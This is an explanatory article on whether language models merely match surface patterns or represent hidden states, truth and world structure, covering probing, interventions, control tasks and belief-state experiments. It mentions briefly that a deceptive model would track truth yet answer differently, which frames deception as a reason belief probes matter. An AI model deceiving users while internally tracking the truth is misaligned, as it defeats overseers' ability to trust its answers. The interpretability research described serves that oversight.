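# Surface Pattern Matching and Internal Representations of Truth and World Structure in Language Models

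## What is a language model trained to do, and what is the dispute about?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Developers train them to predict trillions of words of text, and researchers disagree about what the networks learn from this. On one view, they learn an elaborate record of which words tend to go together. On another, a network that predicts text well also keeps track of what the text is about, such as the position on a game board, where a city lies, or whether a sentence is true. In the abstract of *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues ask whether these networks memorise surface statistics or have an internal representation of the process that produced the text.

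### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program splits the text into tokens before the network processes it. Most English words stay whole, but words in other languages are split more often. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows a German title of 12 words that splits into 27 tokens.

Given the words "So long and thanks for", the network in their running example gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Its vocabulary has only these four tokens, while a real model spreads its probability over many thousands. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its whole answer by repeating these steps.

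The network also learns by next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game devised around 1950 by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each mistake. In training, an algorithm also slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, after each prediction, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

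The adjustment needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token comes down to

loss = −ln *p*(the token that actually came next).

Suppose the next token in the text is "all". The network gave that token a probability of 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If training raises the probability to 0.60, the loss on the same token falls to about 0.51, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. If the next token were instead "that", which the network gave a probability of only 0.08, the loss would be about 2.53. Training lowers the average loss over long runs of text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that during training the network always predicts the next token from the actual text so far, regardless of what it predicted earlier.

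The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct token, not on how it arrived at that probability. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook uses the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" as an example of what a model might learn from. A network could give "2" a high probability because those words often appear together, or because it has some general way of working out square roots, and the loss on this sentence would be the same. Another of their examples, "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", requires a fact about Virginia Woolf, or at least a strong association between her name and the title. Completing a third, "The professor said that", with "he" draws on a habit of writers that may be false of professors. The textbook holds that models acquire knowledge of language and of the world through such predictions. Much of the dispute is about whether "knowledge" is the right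 word for what they acquire.

### Looking inside the network

A language model turns tokens into probabilities through a series of processing steps called layers. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024 of them. Each layer then computes new lists from those of the layer before it, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the network uses the last layer's numbers to compute the probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The network computes new activations for every input, while its parameters stay fixed after training.

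A text's surface features are the properties that can be read directly from it, such as which words occur, in what order and how often. Other properties must be inferred. Jurafsky and Martin give a made-up news item in which Victoria Chen, a bank's finance chief, gets a large pay rise as "the 38-year-old" becomes the company's president. The sentence doesn't state that Chen and the 38-year-old are the same person, but this affects what comes next, such as whether a later pronoun will be "she" or "he". A quantity that shapes the text without appearing in it is a latent variable. The dispute is over whether a language model's activations contain such variables, and whether the network uses them.

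Researchers have two basic tools for finding out. One is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that they train to predict a variable from the network's activations. They run many texts through the network, record the activations, label each text with the variable's true value, and test whether the probe predicts that value correctly for texts it has not seen. They keep the probe simple, often just a weighted sum of the activations (a linear probe), because a powerful one might work out the value on its own from information that the network never combined.

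A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change the activations and observe the effect on the output. The university course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) give a small example. A model reads "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and gives the continuation "35" a probability of 0.40. When the output of one of the model's components is set to zero, the probability drops to 0.15, so that component mattered to the prediction. This result shows little about what the component represented, though. Researchers can learn more by rewriting the activations to encode a different value of the variable and checking whether the output changes exactly as the new value would require.

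*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 article by Li in The Gradient, illustrates both tools with a parable. Two friends play the board game Othello by an open window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can't see the board, starts calling out moves too, and nearly all of them are legal. It might have learned which calls tend to follow which. Then one of the players finds two kinds of birdseed laid out on the sill in a grid that matches the current position (the equivalent of probing). The player rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted (the equivalent of intervention), and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li argues that it is then fair to conclude that the crow relies on more than surface statistics. The seeds are an internal representation, as the term is used below: a pattern that varies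 with some variable and that the system uses in producing its output.

### The parrot and its critics

The best-known phrase for the pattern-matching view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about whether language models were getting too big. They discussed the energy that training consumes, web text that over-represents some groups' opinions, and datasets too large for anyone to document. They used the phrase in a section on why people take the output for meaningful speech. There they described a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" according to probabilities of how those forms combine, with no reference to meaning.

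Emily Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that training text supplies only the forms, so a system trained only on text has no access to the meanings. Bender and Alexander Koller had made this argument in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus. Bender and colleagues grant that newer models write paragraphs that seem coherent, which older models that looked back only a few words could not do. They attribute this coherence to the reader, because people interpret language by picturing who produced it and what that person meant, and do so by habit even when nobody meant anything.

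In the 2021 paper, "stochastic" means that chance governs how linguistic forms are combined. One of its authors later explained the word differently, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong post *hunting undead stochastic parrots*. In that explanation, "stochastic" refers to stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, and "parroting" refers to the way a model follows each text piece by piece and is rewarded for predicting the next piece. The phrase then describes how a model learns, and hardly anyone disputes that description.

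The original passage makes several stronger claims. It denies that a model's text rests on an intention to communicate, on a model of the reader's mind, or on "any model of the world". Probes and interventions can do little to test the claim about intention, but researchers can test the claim about a world model, because it implies that they should not find one inside the network. The passage's claims also had behavioural evidence behind them. When other researchers removed accidental cues from language tests, models that had seemed to understand the material turned out to have relied on the cues. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a wider pattern in which machine-learning systems of that period often solved a task by "shortcuts" and missed the concept their makers wanted them to learn. Such results show what particular models did on particular tests, and are weaker support for a claim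 about every system that learns from text.

People still defend this view. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything at all, and Kelsey Piper objected in a column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Bender defended her side against Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at a public Computer History Museum event called *Parrots vs. Sparks*. People who say "pattern matching" in these exchanges do not always mean the same thing. Some mean stored phrases, some mean a large set of narrow rules, and some mean anything a system could learn from the statistics of text.

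Those on the other side start from the same training procedure, but argue that representing what a text is about helps a network predict it really well, so training should favour networks that do this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is known for a version of this argument. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues more modestly that training a network to predict text leaves open what it computes when it answers a question. He compares this to evolution, which shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction.

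Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To predict this, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, which the text doesn't state. The researchers found that Claude's activations represent this count as a position along a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and that the model compares positions by, in effect, rotating the curve. The count is a simple latent variable, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

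The analogy with evolution supports a weaker conclusion than the example does. It is a good argument against assuming that a model contains only word statistics just because it was trained to predict tokens, but it gives no positive reason to think that a given network represents cities or truth. Alexander writes that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", but even that qualified claim needs evidence in each case.

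### Training after pretraining

Prediction is the first stage of a model's training, called pretraining, though both sides tend to argue as if it were the only one. Pretraining alone leaves a model unhelpful. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity. Jurafsky and Martin list three more stages for current models. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same loss on examples of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and an algorithm makes the preferred one more likely. In the last stage, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and gets a reward when the answer is right.

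These last two stages use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns the reward even if no human ever wrote anything like the solution, so matching existing text is no longer the goal. An argument from next-token prediction, on either side of the dispute, therefore covers only part of what shapes a current model. The essay *polly wants a better argument* uses this point against the "stochastic parrot" argument. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system "trained on string prediction tasks", and if their argument holds only for such systems, it no longer covers the leading ones. The essay also contends that reward from checkable results gives a model some of the contact with meaning that Bender and Koller had found missing. Being marked right or wrong gives a model only limited contact with the world, but more than text alone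 provides.

People who expect language models to form internal representations face a similar problem. If a probe finds a variable in a finished chatbot, either prediction or later training may have produced it. Networks trained only on prediction provide a cleaner test, as do small networks that researchers train from scratch on a single kind of sequence. Pretraining still matters in a finished chatbot, because the later stages start from the pretrained network and the model still produces its answers token by token.

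### Representation is not consciousness

Public arguments about language models often conflate several questions. The museum's debate was about whether chatbots "really understand", which people take to mean anything from answering correctly to having an inner life. Whether a network represents some variable is a narrower question that an experiment can settle. A mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and controls the heating. The strip represents the temperature in that minimal sense, but nobody infers from this that the thermostat has feelings of warmth.

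Li makes the same distinction and declines to say whether the crow understands what it hears or is in any sense intelligent. Alexander is far more willing to compare models with people, but he also separates the two questions. The human brain appears to track location with structures about as strange as Claude's coiled curves, and nobody is aware of them. He writes that if Claude were conscious, it would not be thinking about its curves either. Finding that a model does or does not represent the state of a game or the truth of a sentence would therefore not be evidence either way about whether it is conscious.

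## What would surface pattern matching predict, and how can the prediction be tested?

A finding counts against a view only if it is less probable under that view than under the rival view. So when a probe reads a board position from a network's activations, the result is evidence that the network does more than match patterns only if the probe would be less likely to succeed on a network that just matched patterns.

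### Comparing likelihoods

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let M be the view that a network only matches surface patterns, and W the view that it keeps track of what the text is about. Then

odds of W against M after the finding = odds before × P(finding | W) / P(finding | M).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. For example, someone might start at even odds and think a certain probe result has probability 0.8 if W is true and 0.05 if M is true (both numbers are invented). Seeing that result would move them to odds of 16 to 1 for W. If the result also had probability 0.8 under M, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay even, however high the probe scored.

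Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that the "parrot" view can describe a model's outputs accurately, but does not predict internal structure for concepts that generalises to new cases. This is weaker than predicting that no such structure exists. If a view has no implications for activations, it makes a successful probe neither likely nor unlikely, so a successful probe is only weak evidence against the view. Stronger evidence would require specifying what a pattern matcher would look like inside and then finding a test that it would probably fail.

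By the same rule, a failed probe counts against W only to the extent that W made success with that probe likely. A linear probe, for example, can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

### Three readings of "pattern matching"

On the lookup reading, a model's outputs come from stored word sequences and their frequencies. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model retrieves whatever usually followed those words in its training data. If the whole sequence never appeared there, the model uses only the last few words.

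On the local-rules reading, a language model has many narrow rules tied to particular cues, but no coherent representation of anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an early program of this kind, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program ranks keywords, with "father" above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it asks what else comes to mind about the father. It swaps "you" and "I" to turn remarks into questions, and stores sentences containing "my" to use when it finds no keyword. It doesn't track who the father is or what he fears. The program is only about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A trained network might have millions of such rules, fitted to data instead of written by hand, and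 its lack of a coherent representation would be far harder to detect.

On the broad statistical reading, anything a model learns from regularities in text counts as pattern matching, including latent variables. Gomes and Shyam reject the choice between tracking words and tracking what the words refer to, because the texts that models learn from contain an immense amount of human knowledge. Someone who accepts this can still call the result pattern matching, even when a network computes the position of every piece on a board.

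| Reading | Probes | Interventions | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Recover the words in the input and their usual companions, and little else | Rewriting an unstated variable has no systematic effect | Success depends on how closely the text repeats stored sequences |
| Local rules | Recover many variables, but often fail on a different kind of text | Change the outputs tied to one cue and leave related outputs alone | Success where familiar cues point the right way, failure where they mislead |
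| Broad statistical | Can recover any variable that helps prediction | Can change every output that depends on the variable | No particular limit |

A probe is therefore unlikely to recover something well beyond surface features if the lookup reading is correct. That result would be much less surprising on the local-rules reading, and not surprising on the broad reading. No experiment of this kind can count against the broad reading, but the broad reading doesn't compete with W either, because both allow the same things inside the network.

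### The size of a lookup table

A pure lookup table can be ruled out without examining the network's internals, because it would be too big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-word contexts, and each needs its own entry. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which could fill only a tiny fraction of such a table, and the model has even fewer parameters than training tokens. Too many contexts would remain even without the gibberish that makes up most of them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are around 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words.

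A smaller table would store only the contexts that occurred in the training text and use shorter ones when it found no match. Older language models worked roughly like this. Such a table is feasible, but it can't use something mentioned a page earlier unless nearly the same page occurred in the training text. To do better, a network has to treat many different contexts alike. The serious disagreement is over whether it groups contexts because they share a word or phrase or because they describe the same state of affairs.

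The size argument rules out a lookup table in practice, but Block showed that behaviour alone cannot rule one out in principle. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process. Its answers are sensible whatever anyone types, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

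Block considered the objection that the list would be too large. If 10¹⁵ sentences make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This reply doesn't help someone who thinks that actual language models are lookup tables, since those models have to fit on real computers. Block also suggested a smaller hybrid that combines a limited store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's. This hybrid is close to the local-rules reading, and the size objection has much less force against it.

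*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right about intelligence, a representation is by definition inside the system, so researchers studying representations have to look inside it.

### Information that is present and information that is accessible

Looking inside a system can reveal information that the system has done nothing with, as a variant of Block's machine shows. In this variant, which Block describes, the conversations form a tree, and each exchange moves the machine one branch further along. Its place in the tree fixes everything said so far, so a powerful enough decoder could work out from that place alone what the conversation is about, or whether the last statement was true.

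The same holds for every language model. A network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about anything than the text does. This is the data-processing inequality. For a variable *T*, a text *S* and activations *A*,

I(*T*; *A*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*),

where I(*T*; *A*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *A*) measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *T*. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would then recover everything that anyone could compute from the sentence, and would reveal something about language but nothing about the network.

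Real probes can miss information that a model's activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, an early language model, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the sentence. They estimated how much information each contained about words' parts of speech in eleven languages. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five. In the other six, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word and so contain at least as much information as fastText's numbers. The estimates were negative because the information was harder to extract from BERT with limited training data.

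They conclude that research should focus on ease of extraction, and that anyone who wants to measure the total amount of information should use the most powerful probe available. The total is less relevant to the dispute about pattern matching, because the position on a board can be computed from the list of moves and is therefore present in the input before the network does anything. A network that has computed the position should hold it in a form that its later layers can readily use. A linear probe is a fair, if rough, test of that, since a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives.

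### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even a simple probe can learn a good deal by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way of measuring how much. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, another early language model, using 45 possible tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should get them right only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

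selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high score was likely whether or not ELMo had organised words by grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

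Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. The assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe is also doubtful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that elicits the answer through the model's own prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) develops one alternative, which counts the bits needed to convey the correct labels with the help of the activations, so a probe that is hard to learn gets a worse score.

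Researchers still use control tasks, and often adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity is usually taken to mean that nobody can tell whether the probe exploited spurious features.

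A probe can also be tested on an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the trained one but random parameters. Random processing scrambles the input without destroying it, so a probe can sometimes still reach high accuracy. If it does as well there as on the trained network, training has not made the variable any more accessible. Gomes and Shyam point to work on colours and directions in which probes separated the concepts better in trained models, and they conclude that the models had learned at least something about these properties.

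That conclusion is rightly modest, because training can also make word associations more accessible, so a trained network would beat an untrained one under the lookup and local-rules readings too. Control tasks have a similar limitation. They test whether the probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself, but a highly selective probe may still be detecting a surface feature that happens to accompany the variable.

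### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Researchers need to know how well a probe could score using surface features alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple inputs, such as the letter sequences in a place name. The ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network received. The distance between them is called the headroom. Only a score above the floor can show that the activations carry information beyond the simple inputs.

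The scores here are values of *R*², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. If *T* is the target, *O* the simple inputs and *I* the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*).

If *R*²_H is the probe's score on the activations, the share of the headroom that the probe recovers is

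*U*_H = (*R*²_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested the method on small networks trained on simulated collections of scientific studies, where both reference points can be calculated exactly. Each study reported an estimate of the same underlying effect and the estimate's noise level. The true effects varied from study to study by an amount not included in the network's input. To weight the studies properly, the network had to infer this hidden variation from how much the estimates differed. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' combined weight, which depends on both the reported noise and the hidden variation.

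The reported noise served as the simple input. On its own it predicted almost nothing, giving a floor of 0.012. The full input gave a ceiling of 0.822, and the probe scored 0.64 on the largest network. So

*U*_H = (0.64 − 0.012) / (0.822 − 0.012) = 0.628 / 0.810 ≈ 0.78.

The probe recovered about 78% of what it could have recovered beyond the reported noise. Garg then tested the networks on much noisier studies. The probe's score dropped to 0.40, and the networks' prediction errors rose by a factor of 12 to 15. The noisier data contained less information about the hidden variation, so the ceiling was only 0.466. With the floor now at 0.092, the same formula gives 0.308 / 0.374, or about 0.82. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of what was available, and its lower score alone doesn't show that whatever the networks had learned to represent had broken down.

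The headroom between the floor and the ceiling shrinks if the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, which raises the floor, or if the input contains little information about that variable, which lowers the ceiling. A probe score then does little to distinguish the two views, because they predict nearly the same score.

Researchers had reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without using the chatbot, and it reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot represents its users. Some published probes for Othello boards, places and truth easily beat their surface baselines, but others don't beat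 them at all.

A floor depends on the features used to build it, so a probe that beats a floor built from letter sequences may not beat one built from word associations. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe scores and reporting several floors, each with more features than the last. When researchers don't know how the data arose, they also have to estimate the reference points, and a floor that is too low makes the probe look better than it is.

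### Interventions as a test of use

None of these comparisons shows that a network uses what the probe finds, so researchers also need interventions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a grammatical example. After the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If researchers edit the activations to encode a singular noun, "is" should become more probable than "are".

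The prediction has to be specific to be useful. Almost any large change to a network's activations will make its output worse, so a drop in performance is likely whichever hypothesis is correct. An edit is far less likely to produce exactly the output that a new value of the variable requires, unless the network uses the pattern in the way the researchers suppose. They can check this by making an edit of the same size in a random direction. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may store the same information in a second place.

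A single successful edit is still compatible with the local-rules reading, since "use 'are' after a plural noun" is itself a narrow rule. But if each output depends on its own cue, an edit is much less likely to change several kinds of output, all in the way the new value requires.

Truth is harder to test than grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it might recommend the newspaper. But how a system uses a belief also depends on its goals. A deceptive model would need to track the truth as much as an honest one, but it would give quite different answers. Researchers therefore can't always say what output a successful edit should produce without knowing more about how the model arrives at its answers.

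### What should count as a representation?

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a model represents a property such as grammatical number. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property. The last condition separates representing something from merely being affected by it. For example, if someone holds a lit match near a thermostat in a cold room, the metal strip bends and the heating goes off because the strip has misrepresented the room's temperature.

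Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a representation of truth, or something like a belief. A model can meet them to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But researchers can only check this on settled questions, where true statements, unlike false ones, are nearly always easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe could therefore be tracking truth, ease of verification or scientific acceptance.

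Coherence requires that the decoded values fit together. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same value with its halves reversed, and denying a statement should reverse its value. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two statements should get opposite values. Coherence alone doesn't show that the values track truth, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

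Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement partly on practical grounds, because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. They add that researchers with better methods might find a usable pattern in a representation that now looks scattered.

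Their fourth standard, use, is the one that interventions test. Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's first two conditions, but coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart among Harding's conditions. This difference makes sense because statements on any subject can be true or false, while a square on a board belongs to one game.

The local-rules reading's riskiest prediction about truth also concerns uniformity. A network might mark true statements about cities in one way and true statements about numbers in another, and use both marks correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such a network has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. If the local-rules reading is right, networks are likely to work this way, and a probe trained only on cities is unlikely to work on numbers.

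## Does good prediction require keeping track of hidden states?

Ilya Sutskever made a version of this argument in a 2023 podcast interview, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes him and describes the idea as a natural intuition that nobody had formalized.

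*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a medical example. A hospital report describes a patient who became confused and started to shake on the third day, and then gives the patient's blood ammonia level, which could be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor only had to write down a measurement, but a model predicting the word has to estimate it. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.70 and "normal" 0.20, and the word in the report is "normal". Training then shifts the parameters slightly towards whatever favoured "normal" in this case. According to the page, these shifts build up an understanding of medicine over a great many reports.

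The example shows that medical knowledge would lower the loss, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement a model could get by simpler means. Confusion, tremors and ammonia tend to appear together in reports on liver failure, where ammonia is usually high, so word associations alone might produce the 0.70. Researchers study what prediction strictly requires by using artificial sources of text whose hidden causes they know exactly.

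### Belief states

The usual artificial source of sequences is a hidden Markov model. At each step, it is in one of several hidden states. It emits a token and moves to a new state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens.

Shai and colleagues analyse such machines with computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of how predictable chaotic systems are. An observer who knows all of a machine's probabilities still has to work out its current state. The tokens rarely reveal this with certainty, so the observer assigns each state a probability. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply that anyone holds a belief.

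Each new token changes the belief state according to Bayes' rule. Let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a machine in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After token *x*, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to *x* before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

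A predictor that remembers only its current summary of the past can safely give two pasts, *a* and *b*, the same summary only if

P(future | *a*) = P(future | *b*)

for every possible future, however long. If the two pasts imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for a later token, a predictor that has merged them will do worse when the later token arrives. The belief state is a safe summary, because it fixes the probability of every continuation.

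### The zero-one-random process

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats the cycle. Its three states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, are named after what the machine emits next. An observer who has seen no output gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 1. The machine was either in S₁, where a 1 is certain, or in S_R, where it has probability 1/2. The observer's probability for the 1 was therefore 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the machine was in S₁, it is now in S_R, and if it was in S_R, it is now in S₀. The new probabilities are (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 for S₀, zero for S₁, and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for S_R. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 for S₀, 1/2 for S₁ and zero for S_R.

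If the tokens come in the opposite order, the probabilities after the 0 are 1/3 for S₀ and 2/3 for S₁. Of these two states, only S₁ can emit a 1, so after the 1 the machine must be in S_R.

| Tokens seen | Belief state (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
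| 0 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that. If a predictor treats "1 0" and "0 1" as the same state and then sees another 0, the sequence so far is either 1 0 0, after which a 1 is certain, or 0 1 0, after which a 0 is certain. The two sequences are equally common, so the predictor can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/2. Its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, while an ideal observer's would be zero. Training only on next-token prediction can therefore reward a network for keeping information that doesn't affect its next prediction but improves a later one.

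### Belief states inside small networks

To test whether networks keep such information, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the output of hidden Markov models. At each step, a transformer can use every earlier token in its context, the text it receives. The ones in this study had four layers and a context of at most ten tokens. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the exact belief state from the activations.

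One of the sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state emits a different letter most often, about 77% of the time. Because every state can emit every letter, an observer never becomes certain of the state. The observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point by its own rule, and each rule maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating the rules makes copies within copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal.

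The probe found nearly the same fractal in a plane within the final layer's 64-dimensional activation space. A flexible enough regression might produce the fractal from unrelated data, so the researchers repeated the procedure with the belief states shuffled among the inputs. The target points still formed the fractal, but they were matched to the wrong sequences. This time the regression put all the points at the centre of the triangle, as expected when the activations don't help predict the targets. A probe trained on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal became sharper during the model's training.

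Experiments on Mess3 can't show whether the network represents belief states or only next-token probabilities, because in this process each is a weighted sum of the other (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). A network that represented only the probabilities would contain the same fractal.

The random-random-XOR process helps distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only next-token predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No two tokens are correlated, so counting pairs of tokens reveals nothing about the process. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. These distances matched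 those between the true belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched those between next-token predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31.

The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers measured the distances after fitting the activations to those states. Still, a probe cannot separate two pasts unless their activations differ, so the network must have represented many pasts differently even though they give the same next-token prediction. The probe succeeded only when it used the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues had expected the final layer to lose some of the information, since it only needs to produce the next-token probabilities.

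Ten binary tokens allow at most 1,024 full-length contexts, few enough to store, so size does not rule out a lookup table here. However, a lookup table would not need to place contexts with similar futures near each other. Belief states have this property because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes, contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions. The arrangement is therefore evidence against a lookup table.

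### Changing a network's belief state

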